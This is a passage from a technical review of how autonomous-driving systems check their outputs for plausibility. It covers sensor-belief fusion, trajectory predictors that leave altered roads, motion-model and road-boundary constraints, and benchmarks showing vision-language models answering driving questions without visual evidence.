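A vehicle can also reject a detection as a car but still treat the space as occupied. If lidar points show a large solid object across the lane, the vehicle has to avoid it whether or not it is a plausible car. This rule would keep the overturned lorry as an obstacle. It would not help with a floating box that contains no lidar points, but the vehicle could remove that box with much less risk, provided that lidar has a clear view of the space.

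Keser and colleagues write that a system could re-evaluate a detection or pass on a low trust score instead of discarding the detection. Kimbrell and colleagues' program currently overrules the network, but they suggest that a later version could issue a warning with an explanation or have the network examine an area again. *GACE* (2023) adjusts the detector's confidence using the geometry of a detection and its neighbours. For example, a partly hidden pedestrian may be more believable in a group of pedestrians.

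Geissler and colleagues offer the most precise version of this idea. For each reported object, their method divides a sensor's belief among three possibilities:

*exists = v × o*

*does not exist = v × (1 − o)*

*unknown = 1 − v*

The value *v* is high if the sensor is reliable, the object is within its field of view and nothing blocks the view. The value *o* is high if the object's own attributes agree with expectations. Suppose a camera detects an overturned lorry in clear view, so *v* is 0.9, but its strange position reduces *o* to 0.5. The belief is then 45% that the lorry exists, 45% that it does not, and 10% unknown. If the lorry is at the edge of the camera's view and *v* is only 0.3, the beliefs are 15%, 15% and 70%, so the camera provides little evidence either way.

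The method then combines the sensors' beliefs using the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. It multiplies the beliefs from two sensors for every pair of possibilities, discards the contradictory pairs and rescales the rest. For example, if the radar gives 80% to "exists", 10% to "does not exist" and 10% to "unknown", and the camera gives 45%, 45% and 10%, the combined belief that the lorry exists is 82%. The lorry therefore remains a detected object, although its odd position has lowered the belief that it exists.

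Geissler and colleagues tested their method in simulations of a motorway and a city intersection, with faults such as a sensor pointing in the wrong direction. The faults produced recognizable patterns of implausible results, but they did not test overturned vehicles or other rare objects. They also distinguish the probability that an object exists from the risk it poses, which depends on the situation. A 30% chance of a lorry across the vehicle's own lane may justify slowing down at once, while the same chance of a parked car well away from the road may require no action.

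## Predicted paths that leave the road

A vehicle can detect a car correctly and still predict that the car will drive through a wall a few seconds later. Path predictors usually receive a detailed map along with the recent positions of nearby road users, so a program can compare each predicted path with the drivable area. On standard test data, almost all the paths predicted by the leading networks of the early 2020s stayed within that area. When Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) bent the roads in the test data for *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, the same networks often predicted paths that left the road.

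### Bending real roads

The scenes came from Argoverse, a dataset recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami. A network receives two seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicts the next three. Bahari and colleagues rotated each map so that the vehicle drove along the *x*-axis, then moved every point of the road sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it lies:

*new y = y + f(x − b)*

The bend starts *b* = 5 metres ahead. The function *f* is zero before that, so the road behind the vehicle keeps its shape. They used three functions, each with adjustable settings:

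- A smooth turn follows a curve such as *f(u)* = 0.002*u*³ for the first 10 metres and then continues straight. With these settings, the road points 31 degrees away from its old direction after the bend.
- A double turn subtracts a second copy of the same curve that starts later. If it starts 10 metres later, the road ends up parallel to its old course but 6 metres to the side.
- A ripple uses *f(u)* = 6 (1 − cos(2π × 0.017*u*)), which swings the road 12 metres to the side and back every 59 metres.

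A bend is a fair test only if a real vehicle could drive through it. Tyres can supply a limited sideways force, so a bend of radius *R* has a maximum speed:

*v_max = √(μ g R)*

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², and *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, which Bahari and colleagues set to 0.7. The ripple above has a radius of about 14.6 metres at its tightest point, so the limit is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. If the recorded vehicle approached faster than this, they slowed it down. They also ran a rule-based program that follows the centre of the lane within a vehicle's physical limits. It almost never left the altered roads, which is good evidence that a competent driver could follow them.

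### How often the networks left the road

The off-road rate has two versions. The rate by path is the share of predicted paths with at least one point outside the drivable area, and the rate by point is the share of all predicted points outside it. If a network predicts 100 paths of 30 points each, and 20 of those paths each have six points off the road, the rate is 20% by path and 4% by point.

For each network and scene, Bahari and colleagues tried 60 alterations and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. All values in the table are percentages.

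| Predictor | Ordinary roads: by path | Ordinary roads: by point | Altered roads: by path | Altered roads: by point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 1 | 82 | 43 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 0 | 66 | 23 |
| WIMP | 1 | 0 | 63 | 22 |
| Rule-based program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than 90% of the few off-road cases on ordinary roads came from errors in the dataset's map, so the networks did even better there than the table shows. On the altered roads, the LaneGCN paths that left the road had, on average, about a third of their points outside it.

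The 66% is the share of scenes in which at least one of the attempted bends led LaneGCN's prediction off the road, not the chance that it fails at a randomly chosen bend. The bends that made LaneGCN fail also sent 61% of WIMP's paths and 82% of DATF's off the road, so the problem is not unique to LaneGCN. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads that resemble the altered ones, and LaneGCN's predictions left the road at some of them too. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate for real roads.

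The likely cause is that a vehicle's recent movement usually predicts its next three seconds very well. A vehicle on a straight road mostly continues straight, and one halfway round a corner mostly keeps turning. A network can therefore score well in training while making little use of the map. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes the same weakness, which appears when a vehicle is approaching a turn but has not started turning.

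Bahari and colleagues then trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of ordinary and altered scenes. On altered roads, the share of predicted paths that left the road fell from 66% to 46%, and the share of predicted points off the road fell from 23% to 14%. The network's average error on ordinary roads stayed at 1.35 metres. The same three functions generated both the test roads and the new training roads, so the gain on other shapes may be smaller. Even after the extra training, the search still found a bend that led to an off-road prediction in almost half of the scenes. Other researchers have tried to design networks that cannot predict such paths.

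### Turns that tyres cannot make

A path can also stay on the road and still be physically infeasible, meaning that no vehicle could drive it. The sideways acceleration a turn requires is

*a = v² / R*

where *v* is the speed. Suppose a network predicts that a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) will take a turn with a radius of 8 metres. The turn requires 100 / 8 = 12.5 m/s². With a friction of 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, ordinary tyres can supply at most 0.8 × 9.81 = 7.8 m/s². The car would have to slow to about 8 m/s first or take a turn with a radius of at least 13 metres.

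Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, apply this limit to braking and turning together, because both draw on the same grip:

*√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ 0.8 g*

Here *a_x* is the acceleration along the path and *a_y* the acceleration across it. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² has only about 5 m/s² left for turning. Mammen and colleagues also use a stricter sideways limit of 3 m/s² for comfortable motorway driving. The sideways acceleration in the example turn is more than four times this limit. Real drivers sometimes exceed it too, so the researchers compare the share of generated paths that pass their tests with the share of recorded paths that pass.

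Other researchers define infeasibility more loosely. Some test only whether a vehicle's steering could produce the turn, regardless of speed. A car can steer through an 8-metre turn in a car park, so the example would pass this test.

### Passing the output through a motion model

The first architectural constraint is to have the network predict how a driver would operate the vehicle, then calculate the path from that prediction. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues developed this method at Uber's self-driving unit and described it in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019). Most networks at the time predicted only the positions of a vehicle's centre, and a program worked out the direction it faced from consecutive positions. Small position errors can then make a slow car appear to spin. At 2 m/s, a car moves 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so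 a sideways error of 10 centimetres changes the direction it appears to face by 27 degrees.

For every tenth of a second over the next six seconds, Cui and colleagues' network outputs an acceleration *a* and a steering angle *γ*. A final layer limits them to 8 m/s² and 45 degrees in either direction and calculates the vehicle's next state:

*β = arctan(l_r tan γ / (l_f + l_r))*

*new x = x + v cos(ψ + β) Δt*

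*new y = y + v sin(ψ + β) Δt*

*new heading = ψ + (v / l_r) sin β Δt*

*new speed = v + a Δt*

In these equations, *l_f* and *l_r* are the distances from the vehicle's centre to its front and rear axles, *ψ* is its heading, and *β* is the angle between the heading and the centre's direction of motion. If both distances are 1.4 metres, the speed is 10 m/s and the steering angle is 5 degrees, *β* is 2.5 degrees and the heading changes by 1.8 degrees in a tenth of a second. The vehicle follows a circle with a radius of 32 metres.

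Training doesn't require a record of how the driver steered. The equations are smooth, so the training program can trace an error in the final position back through them to the steering and acceleration that caused it.

Cui and colleagues compared several output layers on 240 hours of recorded driving. The table gives the errors of the most likely path after six seconds and the share of infeasible paths.

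| What the network outputs | Position error | Heading error | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 4.25 m | 7.69° | 26.0% |
| Positions and headings | 4.32 m | 7.09° | 20.7% |
| A constant speed and direction | 5.79 m | 8.00° | 0.0% |
| A constant acceleration and turning rate | 4.61 m | 8.68° | 0.0% |
| Acceleration and steering at every step | 4.21 m | 4.92° | 0.0% |

The motion model eliminated infeasible paths without reducing accuracy, and it clearly improved the predicted headings. The two layers with constant values also produced no infeasible paths, but they predicted positions less accurately because real drivers change their steering and speed within six seconds.

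However, the zero in the last row covers only steering geometry. Cui and colleagues counted a path as infeasible if its turning radius fell below the minimum for that type of vehicle, about 3 metres for a mid-sized car. The 8-metre turn at 10 m/s needs a steering angle of about 20 degrees, well within the 45-degree limit, so the layer can still output it. At full steering and the same speed, the sideways acceleration would be about 32 m/s², more than three times gravity. A developer could prevent turns that are too sharp for the speed by reducing the permitted steering angle as speed rises.

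The equations also assume that the vehicle steers with its front wheels and does not skid. A pickup towed backwards, as in Waymo's Phoenix collisions, does not move this way. Above all, the motion model contains no information about the road, so a smooth path that a vehicle could physically follow can still lead into a building.

### Choosing from a set of paths

*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) treats path prediction as a choice among complete paths that a program prepares. The network receives only an overhead image of the map and nearby traffic, along with the vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and uses a softmax to give each path a probability. Because the network only assigns probabilities to prepared paths, it cannot generate a jagged path of its own.

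The fixed set is a small selection from 20,000 recorded paths, chosen to cover them all. One path covers another if the two are never farther apart than a chosen tolerance. The program repeatedly adds the path that covers the most uncovered ones until none are left. For the nuScenes dataset, a tolerance of 8 metres required 64 paths, while a tolerance of 2 metres required 2,206. Two metres is still more than half the width of a typical lane, so even the best path in the set can put a car in the wrong lane.

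The paths in the fixed set come from real driving, but the vehicle in the current scene may be unable to follow some of them. A stationary car cannot follow the path of one that was already travelling at 15 m/s. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore also built dynamic sets, which start from the vehicle's current speed and calculate paths for many combinations of forward and sideways acceleration. A sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² gives a turning radius of 25 metres at 10 m/s and about 6 metres at 5 m/s. The 8-metre turn at 10 m/s would appear in such a set only if the developer had included a sideways acceleration of 12.5 m/s². A limit on sideways acceleration is better than a fixed limit on steering because it takes speed into account.

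On nuScenes, a combination of 92 fixed paths and 682 dynamic ones worked best. In 33% of cases, at least one of its five most likely paths stayed within 2 metres of the vehicle's real path for the full six seconds, compared with 10% for the best earlier method. Its single most likely path was slightly more accurate than that of the best earlier network, with an average error of 3.87 metres against 4.13 metres. On the company's own larger dataset, the average error of its most likely path was slightly higher than an earlier network's.

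A path set may contain no path for what the driver is about to do, which is the same closed-world problem as a segmentation network having no class for mattresses. The sets also ignore the map, so they include a left turn even where there is no road on the left. Phan-Minh and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions can leave the road. The network only learns to give such paths a low probability. The networks that Bahari and colleagues tested had learned to stay on the road in the same way, and their predictions could still leave it when the road was bent.

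### Building paths between the edges of the road

Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, built the map into the output itself. They point out that later methods filter off-road paths out of a fixed set, but that what remains still comes from the training data and may not fit a new road. Their method constructs new paths for each scene:

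1. A program finds the lanes the vehicle may be in and uses the map to trace which lanes it can legally reach.
2. It groups these lanes by direction, such as straight on or right, and extracts the left and right edges of each group. An edge is up to 150 metres long, with a point every metre, and a scene can have up to six pairs of edges.
3. For each pair of opposite points, the network outputs two weights that are positive and add up to one. The weighted average of the two points is a point on the path.
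4. The network also predicts the acceleration at every time step, up to 8 m/s² in either direction, which determines how far along the path the vehicle will be.
5. A motion model follows the path and produces the final prediction.

The third step keeps the path on the road:

*p = w L + (1 − w) R*

*L* and *R* are the opposite points on the left and right edges, and *w* is the left weight. If the edges are 7 metres apart and *w* is 0.75, the path runs 1.75 metres from the left edge. Any value of *w* between 0 and 1 keeps the point within the edges, even in an unusual scene.

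The motion model steers towards a point 10 metres ahead on the path. If that point is *d* metres to the side of the vehicle, the curvature (one divided by the turning radius) is 2*d* / 10². A point 1 metre to the side gives a turn with a radius of 50 metres. The model caps the curvature at 0.3 per metre, which is a minimum radius of 3.3 metres. Like Cui and colleagues' limit, this cap does not depend on speed, so it still allows the 8-metre turn at 10 m/s.

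#### Results on ordinary roads

Abouelazm and colleagues added their method to HPTR, an existing path predictor, and tested it on Argoverse 2, a newer dataset with six-second predictions. They compared it with the original HPTR and with a version with a motion model but no road edges. The networks predict six paths for each vehicle. A miss means that all six end more than 2 metres from the vehicle's real position.

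| Measure | Original HPTR | With motion model | With road edges and motion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, best of six paths | 0.88 m | 1.10 m | 0.95 m |
| Final error, best of six paths | 1.71 m | 2.01 m | 1.82 m |
| Average error, most likely path | 2.24 m | 2.50 m | 2.27 m |
| Final error, most likely path | 5.60 m | 6.12 m | 5.51 m |
| Misses | 26% | 31% | 30% |

The constrained network is slightly less accurate than the original HPTR by most measures, though its most likely path ends a little closer to the recorded endpoint. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from noise in the recordings. In the validation data, 28.9% of the recorded paths break a limit on acceleration or curvature, presumably because of tracking errors, since real vehicles drove them. Even a motion model that follows the recordings as closely as its limits allow has an average error of 0.21 metres.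 The original HPTR can reproduce the noise. At least one step is infeasible in 89.1% of its paths, whereas the constrained network's paths contain no infeasible steps.

#### Results on altered roads

For the main test, Abouelazm and colleagues applied each of Bahari and colleagues' three alterations to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, 18 times at different strengths. With the original HPTR, 66% of the predicted paths had at least one point off the road, compared with 1.0% for the constrained network. Of all the predicted points, 26.2% were off the road with the original and 0.3% with the constrained network. The constrained network still made some errors because the program slightly smooths the road edges before using them.

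The 66% is higher than the rate for any single kind of bend (ripples were the worst, at 61%), so it seems to be the rate for the worst alteration of each scene, not an average over all of them. The published percentages are consistent with 600 paths, six for each scene, which would make 1.0% only six paths. A test of that size is too small to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 0.5% or 2%, but the difference between 1% and 66% is far too large to be due to chance.

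The off-road rate also treats a vehicle as a point. If the predicted path of a 1.8-metre-wide car's centre is half a metre inside the road edge, the prediction counts as on the road, although 40 centimetres of the car's width are outside.

The validation data also include U-turns, which are absent from the training data. For left U-turns, the best of the original HPTR's six paths ended 20.2 metres from the vehicle's real position on average. With the motion model alone the error was 28.0 metres, and with the road edges it was 3.8 metres. The improvement must come from the edges, because the motion model alone increased the error. Under the 2-metre standard, all three networks still missed every U-turn.

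### Penalties during training

A penalty is easier to add than a new output layer. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, identify a reason why ordinary training permits off-road paths. A network typically predicts six paths, but training corrects only the one closest to what the driver really did. The other five can run through a building without increasing the loss. Rahimi and Alahi therefore add a term that covers all of them:

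*L_off = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_t max(φ(y_i,t) + m, 0)*

*M* is the number of paths, and *y_i,t* is the position on path *i* at time *t*. *φ* is the distance to the edge of the drivable area, which is positive outside and negative inside, and *m* is a safety margin. With a margin of 1 metre, a point 2 metres outside the road adds 3 to the sum, a point 40 centimetres inside adds 0.6, and a point 3 metres inside adds nothing. The penalty grows the farther a point is from the road, so training pushes stray points back towards it.

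Rahimi and Alahi tested the penalty on two networks and two datasets, using the same kinds of bend as Bahari and colleagues. Their off-road score is based on this sum of distances, so it is not a percentage. A lower score is better.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary roads: without penalty | Ordinary roads: with penalty | Altered roads: without penalty | Altered roads: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
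| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 | 1.58 | 8.89 | 7.41 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 4.16 | 1.69 |
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 1.93 | 1.09 | 4.69 | 3.34 |
| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 1.01 |

The penalty had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Wayformer's average error on nuScenes, for example, went from 1.08 to 1.07 metres. But in three of the four rows, the penalty reduced the off-road score by a smaller percentage on altered roads than on ordinary ones (17% compared with 42% for Wayformer on nuScenes). In every row, the network with the penalty still scored worse on altered roads than the network without it did on ordinary roads. The main weakness of a penalty when inputs are unusual is that it acts only during training, so its effect may not carry over to new roads, whereas the weighted average of two road edges works in the same way everywhere.

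Rahimi and Alahi also penalized paths that run against the direction of traffic. An off-road rate does not count such paths, because the wrong side of the road is still part of the road. This penalty more than halved Wayformer's direction error on Argoverse 2, from 4.24 to 1.89, and halved its off-road score.

#### Why a penalty can miss the errors that matter

Many newer predictors are diffusion models, which generate a path by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) explains why simply penalizing a path for leaving the road has little effect on them. In training, the network receives real paths with added noise. When the noise is low, these paths are almost entirely on the road, so the penalty is close to zero and the network learns little from it. When the network generates its own path, an early mistake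 can persist into the last steps. The network then has to correct a nearly finished path that lies off the road, which it rarely encountered in training.

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and pushes the path towards the road at each step of generation, but this can distort the movement. Liang and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated balls that bounce around a box. Pushing the balls apart during generation eliminated every overlap, but it made the balls jitter, and their energy deviated from the correct value about 74 times as much as it did without the correction.

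In Liang and colleagues' own method, the network generates complete paths during training. The program measures how much each finished path violates the constraints, then adjusts the network through all the steps that produced the path to reduce the violation. A second loss keeps the paths close to real driving. The table shows results for a single merging site in the INTERACTION dataset, where the network used one second of observed traffic to predict the next three. The last column shows how far apart the endpoints of six generated paths are.

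| Method | Off-road | Collisions | Spread of path ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.03% | 0.42% | 2.75 |
| Simple training penalty | 8.52% | 0.34% | 2.67 |
| Correction during generation | 3.78% | 0.29% | 1.92 |
| Training on complete generated paths | 0.30% | 0.00% | 1.91 |

The new method also matched the real paths about as well as the others did, but its predicted paths were about 30% less spread out than the unconstrained network's. Some of the lost variety must be unwanted off-road paths, but some may be unusual manoeuvres that a vehicle should prepare for. The spread alone does not show how much of the loss is of each kind.

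An off-road rate of 0.30% is very low, but it was measured in ordinary traffic, not on altered roads, and the method doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. Liang and colleagues' network still applies the constraint after training, calculating at every step which direction would reduce the violation. It may therefore perform better on a new road than a network that uses a penalty only in training, but this needs to be tested.

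The paths also remain physically doubtful. The highest sideways speed of the generated vehicles was 0.43, compared with 0.02 in the recordings and 0.41 without the constraint. The vehicles stay on the road but slide across it in a way real vehicles do not. A motion model like that of Cui and colleagues would limit this sliding, so combining the two kinds of constraint could help.

### When the map is wrong

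In all the tests with altered roads, the network received a map that exactly matched the unfamiliar road. These tests therefore provide no evidence about predictions made with outdated or incorrect maps.

When a construction crew closes one carriageway and sends its traffic across to the other, a predictor that builds its paths between the road edges on an old map will predict that every car stays on the closed carriageway. The off-road rate will still be zero if a tester calculates it with the same map. A network without hard constraints might predict that each car will follow the ones ahead, because it can give the movement of the cars ahead more weight than the map.

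Some map errors are easy to notice. Abouelazm and colleagues' program could not extract any edges in 0.28% of the Argoverse 2 scenarios (about 700 of 250,000) because the map had missing lanes or gaps in the drivable area. A vehicle can respond to such a failure by switching to another predictor. An outdated edge is more dangerous because the program extracts it without failing. To notice the error, a vehicle would have to compare the map with the cones, barriers and lane markings that its sensors detect, but Waymo's cars seem to have misinterpreted these in several closed lanes.

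### Drivers who really leave the road

Drivers sometimes mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass, turn into driveways that are missing from the map, or fall asleep and drift off the road. A predictor that keeps every path between the road's edges cannot forecast any of these movements. The usual accuracy figures may hide this problem. Phan-Minh and colleagues, for example, removed vehicles that drive off the map from their nuScenes data, so failing to predict those vehicles' paths did not lower a predictor's measured accuracy.

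The most dangerous case is probably an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line. At 15 m/s and an angle of 10 degrees, the car moves sideways at 2.6 m/s and crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.3 seconds. It stays on asphalt, but the edges used by Abouelazm and colleagues enclose only the road in a vehicle's legal directions of travel, so each new prediction would show the car returning to its own side. Uber's software made a similar error in Tempe when it assumed that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

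One possible safeguard is a second, much simpler forecast that continues another vehicle's current movement and ignores the map. If the two forecasts disagree and the simple one predicts a collision, the automated vehicle could slow down. The simple forecast is useful only for a short time. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, such a method had an average error of 4.0 metres after three seconds, against 1.3 metres for their network. It would also predict at every bend that cars were about to leave the road. Limiting the warning to the next second or so would reduce false alarms.

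An advantage of penalties is that a network trained with one can still predict that a car will leave the road if the car's movement strongly suggests it. But this flexibility also allows implausible predictions on unfamiliar roads, so a developer has to decide whether those are worse than missing a real departure. For a vehicle that may cross into oncoming traffic, being able to predict the unlikely path seems more important than a perfect off-road rate.

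### Feasible paths that are still wrong

A predicted path can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. In Cui and colleagues' test, the network that assumed a constant speed and direction produced no infeasible paths, but its position error was 1.5 metres larger than that of the network with 26% infeasible paths. Likewise, a boundary-based predictor can keep the path on the road but predict the wrong exit at a junction or the wrong speed.

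A wrong path that stays on the road is harder to notice than one that runs through a building. An off-road path shows that the network has failed to use the map properly. If the same network can only output paths between the road's edges, this failure may produce an ordinary-looking path, which will pass the checks applied after the network. In the product of risk factors, the constraint lowers *p*, the chance of an implausible output, but it does not reduce wrong outputs that look plausible.

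The 1.0% off-road rate on altered roads is therefore incomplete evidence that the constrained network predicts well there. Abouelazm and colleagues show an example in which its predicted path closely follows the correct one, but their comparison on altered roads measures only off-road rates. Distance errors on the same roads would show whether the network predicts that the vehicle will slow down for the bend and take the right line through it, or whether the edges only keep a poor prediction on the asphalt.

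## Systems that drive or describe a scene directly from camera images

Many of the checks described so far need an intermediate result, such as a labelled pixel, a box or another driver's predicted path. An end-to-end driving system may produce none of these, because one network turns camera images directly into a steering angle or a planned path for the vehicle. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E*, a paper from Waymo, that this makes the system simpler and less dependent on human labels. But if such a network steers towards a wall, a developer cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the wall, mistook it for road or planned badly around it.

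Newer systems also generate text. A vision-language model (VLM) receives images and a question and generates an answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a planned path, often after generating an explanation for it. The text can replace the missing intermediate results only if it describes the scene accurately and the path follows from the text.

### Predicting failures from reconstruction errors

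A single steering angle is hard to check. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that nobody usually knows the best angle for a new scene, and that a failure results from a chain of inaccurate angles. They therefore counted only collisions and departures from the road as failures, and tried to predict them from the camera images. Their tool, SelfOracle, works in four steps:

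1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it, learns from images of normal driving.
2. A program calculates the reconstruction error of each image, which is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. From this curve it chooses a threshold that only a small share of normal errors should exceed, such as one in 1,000.
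4. While the car drives, the tool follows the error over successive images and raises an alarm if it becomes too high.

SelfOracle's autoencoder was trained only on normal scenes, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. Stocco and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by adding darkness, rain and snow, which were absent from the steering networks' training data. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. A car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in six seconds, which is enough to stop or hand over control.

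The reconstruction error, like a distance between raw pixels, responds far more to bad weather than to a small object. Suppose the average squared error is 0.010 for ordinary pixels and 0.200 for the pixels of a mattress that covers 0.25% of the image. The mattress raises the average error of the whole image only to about 0.0105, whereas rain that doubles the error everywhere raises it to 0.020. The autoencoder also doesn't take the steering network into account, so it raises an alarm for a strange scene that the network would handle well.

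Later methods address parts of this problem. Distance-aware networks such as SNGP compare learned features instead of raw pixels, so a small object can affect the comparison more. Current end-to-end systems usually plan a path several seconds ahead, so a program can calculate how often those paths leave the road.

Some planners use the path to select which part of the image to process. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes 64 paths and projects a three-metre-wide corridor around each one into the camera images. It processes the image blocks along that corridor at full resolution before scoring the path. A corridor covers 8.4 of 64 blocks on average, so a mattress in the way takes up roughly eight times as large a share of the corridor's blocks as of the whole view. Processing the same number of randomly chosen blocks made the planner worse, and processing all of them was less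 effective than processing only the corridor.

GGDriver ranks the 64 paths and outputs the one with the highest score, even if all of them are bad, so it does not replace SelfOracle's alarm. Its scorer also applies no explicit rule, such as a ban on driving through solid objects.

### Answers that persist without an image

The DriveBench benchmark tests whether vision-language models (VLMs) base their answers about traffic on the camera images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) took 200 moments from DriveLM, a set of driving scenes with questions and answers, and asked 1,261 questions about them. The questions cover perception (what is in the scene and what an object is doing), prediction (what will happen next), planning (which actions are safe) and behaviour (how the car itself will steer and at what speed).

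The researchers compared clean images with images damaged in 15 ways, including fog, water on the lens, motion blur, lost frames and compression errors. They also replaced the images with black ones, leaving only the text of the question. Across all the settings, the benchmark has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs.

In the original data, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement, so a model could score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues selected a more balanced set. They also removed questions that require several consecutive images and favoured ones that GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, could interpret.

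The 12 models tested were GPT-4o, nine general models with openly available weights, and two models trained for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. All of them predate 2025, so the scores are out of date. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly by each model with published results in both settings. Guessing would give about 33% for perception and 25% for behaviour.

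| Model | Perception: clean image | Perception: no image | Behaviour: clean image | Behaviour: no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
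| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

On perception, the first four models were about as accurate with a black image as with a real one. They could still do much better than guessing because the questions contain clues. For example, a question may name the camera and give the object's position in the image, and a vehicle in the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight. The other three models lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy with black images, so they were using the images. On behaviour, most models were close to guessing even with clean images, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

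Results were similar for written answers, which Xie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, grade from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with none. But on prediction questions, removing the images cut the larger Qwen2-VL's score from 49.4 to 5.6 and DriveLM-Agent's from 44.3 to 4.7. Many models, but not all, therefore invented answers without visual evidence.

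People's accuracy dropped considerably on the damaged images, which means that the damage had removed useful information. This suggests that the models' stable scores on the same images were not a sign of robustness. In one example, water covered the camera views, and most of the models' answers mentioned pedestrians and traffic signals that were not visible. In another, GPT-4o interpreted motion blur as evidence that the car was driving fast.

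The models could often recognize the damage when asked about it. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of weather damage in 69.7% of cases, yet it answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. When the question mentioned the damage, several models more often wrote that they could not determine the answer, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy dropped by 19.6 percentage points on average. A developer could have the model assess the image before answering, but would have to measure how many correct answers it loses by being more cautious.

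DriveBench mainly tests models on corrupted images of ordinary scenes, so it does not measure how often they misread unusual scenes, such as an overturned lorry. Its most useful contribution is the comparison with black images, which shows how much of its score a model could have earned without using the camera.

### Why text-similarity scores miss invented content

Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a reference answer by counting shared words. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Suppose the reference is "The traffic light ahead is red":

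| Answer | Words in the same order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic light ahead is green | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Stop, because the signal shows red | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

A dangerous answer can get a much higher ROUGE-L score than a safe one if it copies the wording of the expected sentence. Driving answers often follow fixed patterns, so a model can learn the pattern from a small dataset without getting better at recognizing what the image shows. DriveLM-Agent, which was trained on such answers, had by far the best ROUGE-L scores on prediction questions, but GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL did better when GPT-3.5 graded the content. Content grades varied widely among answers with a ROUGE-L of around 0.2.

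A language model is a better grader, but it can also give points for answers that the tested model could have guessed. In the example with water on the lenses, Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians, which are safe guesses on almost any city street. It received 60 of 100 points, 25 of them for clarity and grammar. The scene did contain a red light and a cyclist, so the guess partly matched the reference answer.

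Graders also need enough information. Xie and colleagues show an answer that received 86 points when the grader had only scoring rules and the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. Even the strictest version compares the answer with a text, so to find out whether the answer depends on the image, a tester has to change the image and check whether the answer changes.

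### Checking answers against detected objects

A direct way to limit invented content is to require every claim to be based on a detected object. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, combine separate detectors for camera, lidar, radar and fused data with a language model. A program first merges the detections into one list. If the camera and lidar detectors place the same car in slightly different positions, the program lists it once, at a position weighted toward the more reliable sensor.

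The language model then has to cite an object's list number for every statement it makes about the scene. A second prompt instructs it to look for and correct contradictions between its draft and the list. If contradictions remain after a set number of attempts, the system lowers its confidence in the answer and marks the answer as not fully verified.

Liu and colleagues tested four language models on questions about nuScenes driving scenes. They first gave each model the raw text from all the detectors, then the merged list with a short summary. An answer counts as invented if it mentions an object or relation that the scene does not support. All values are percentages.

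| Language model | Accuracy: raw detections | Accuracy: merged list | Invented content: raw detections | Invented content: merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 45 | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Qwen-14B | 50 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 30 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 55 | 78 | 20 | 5 |

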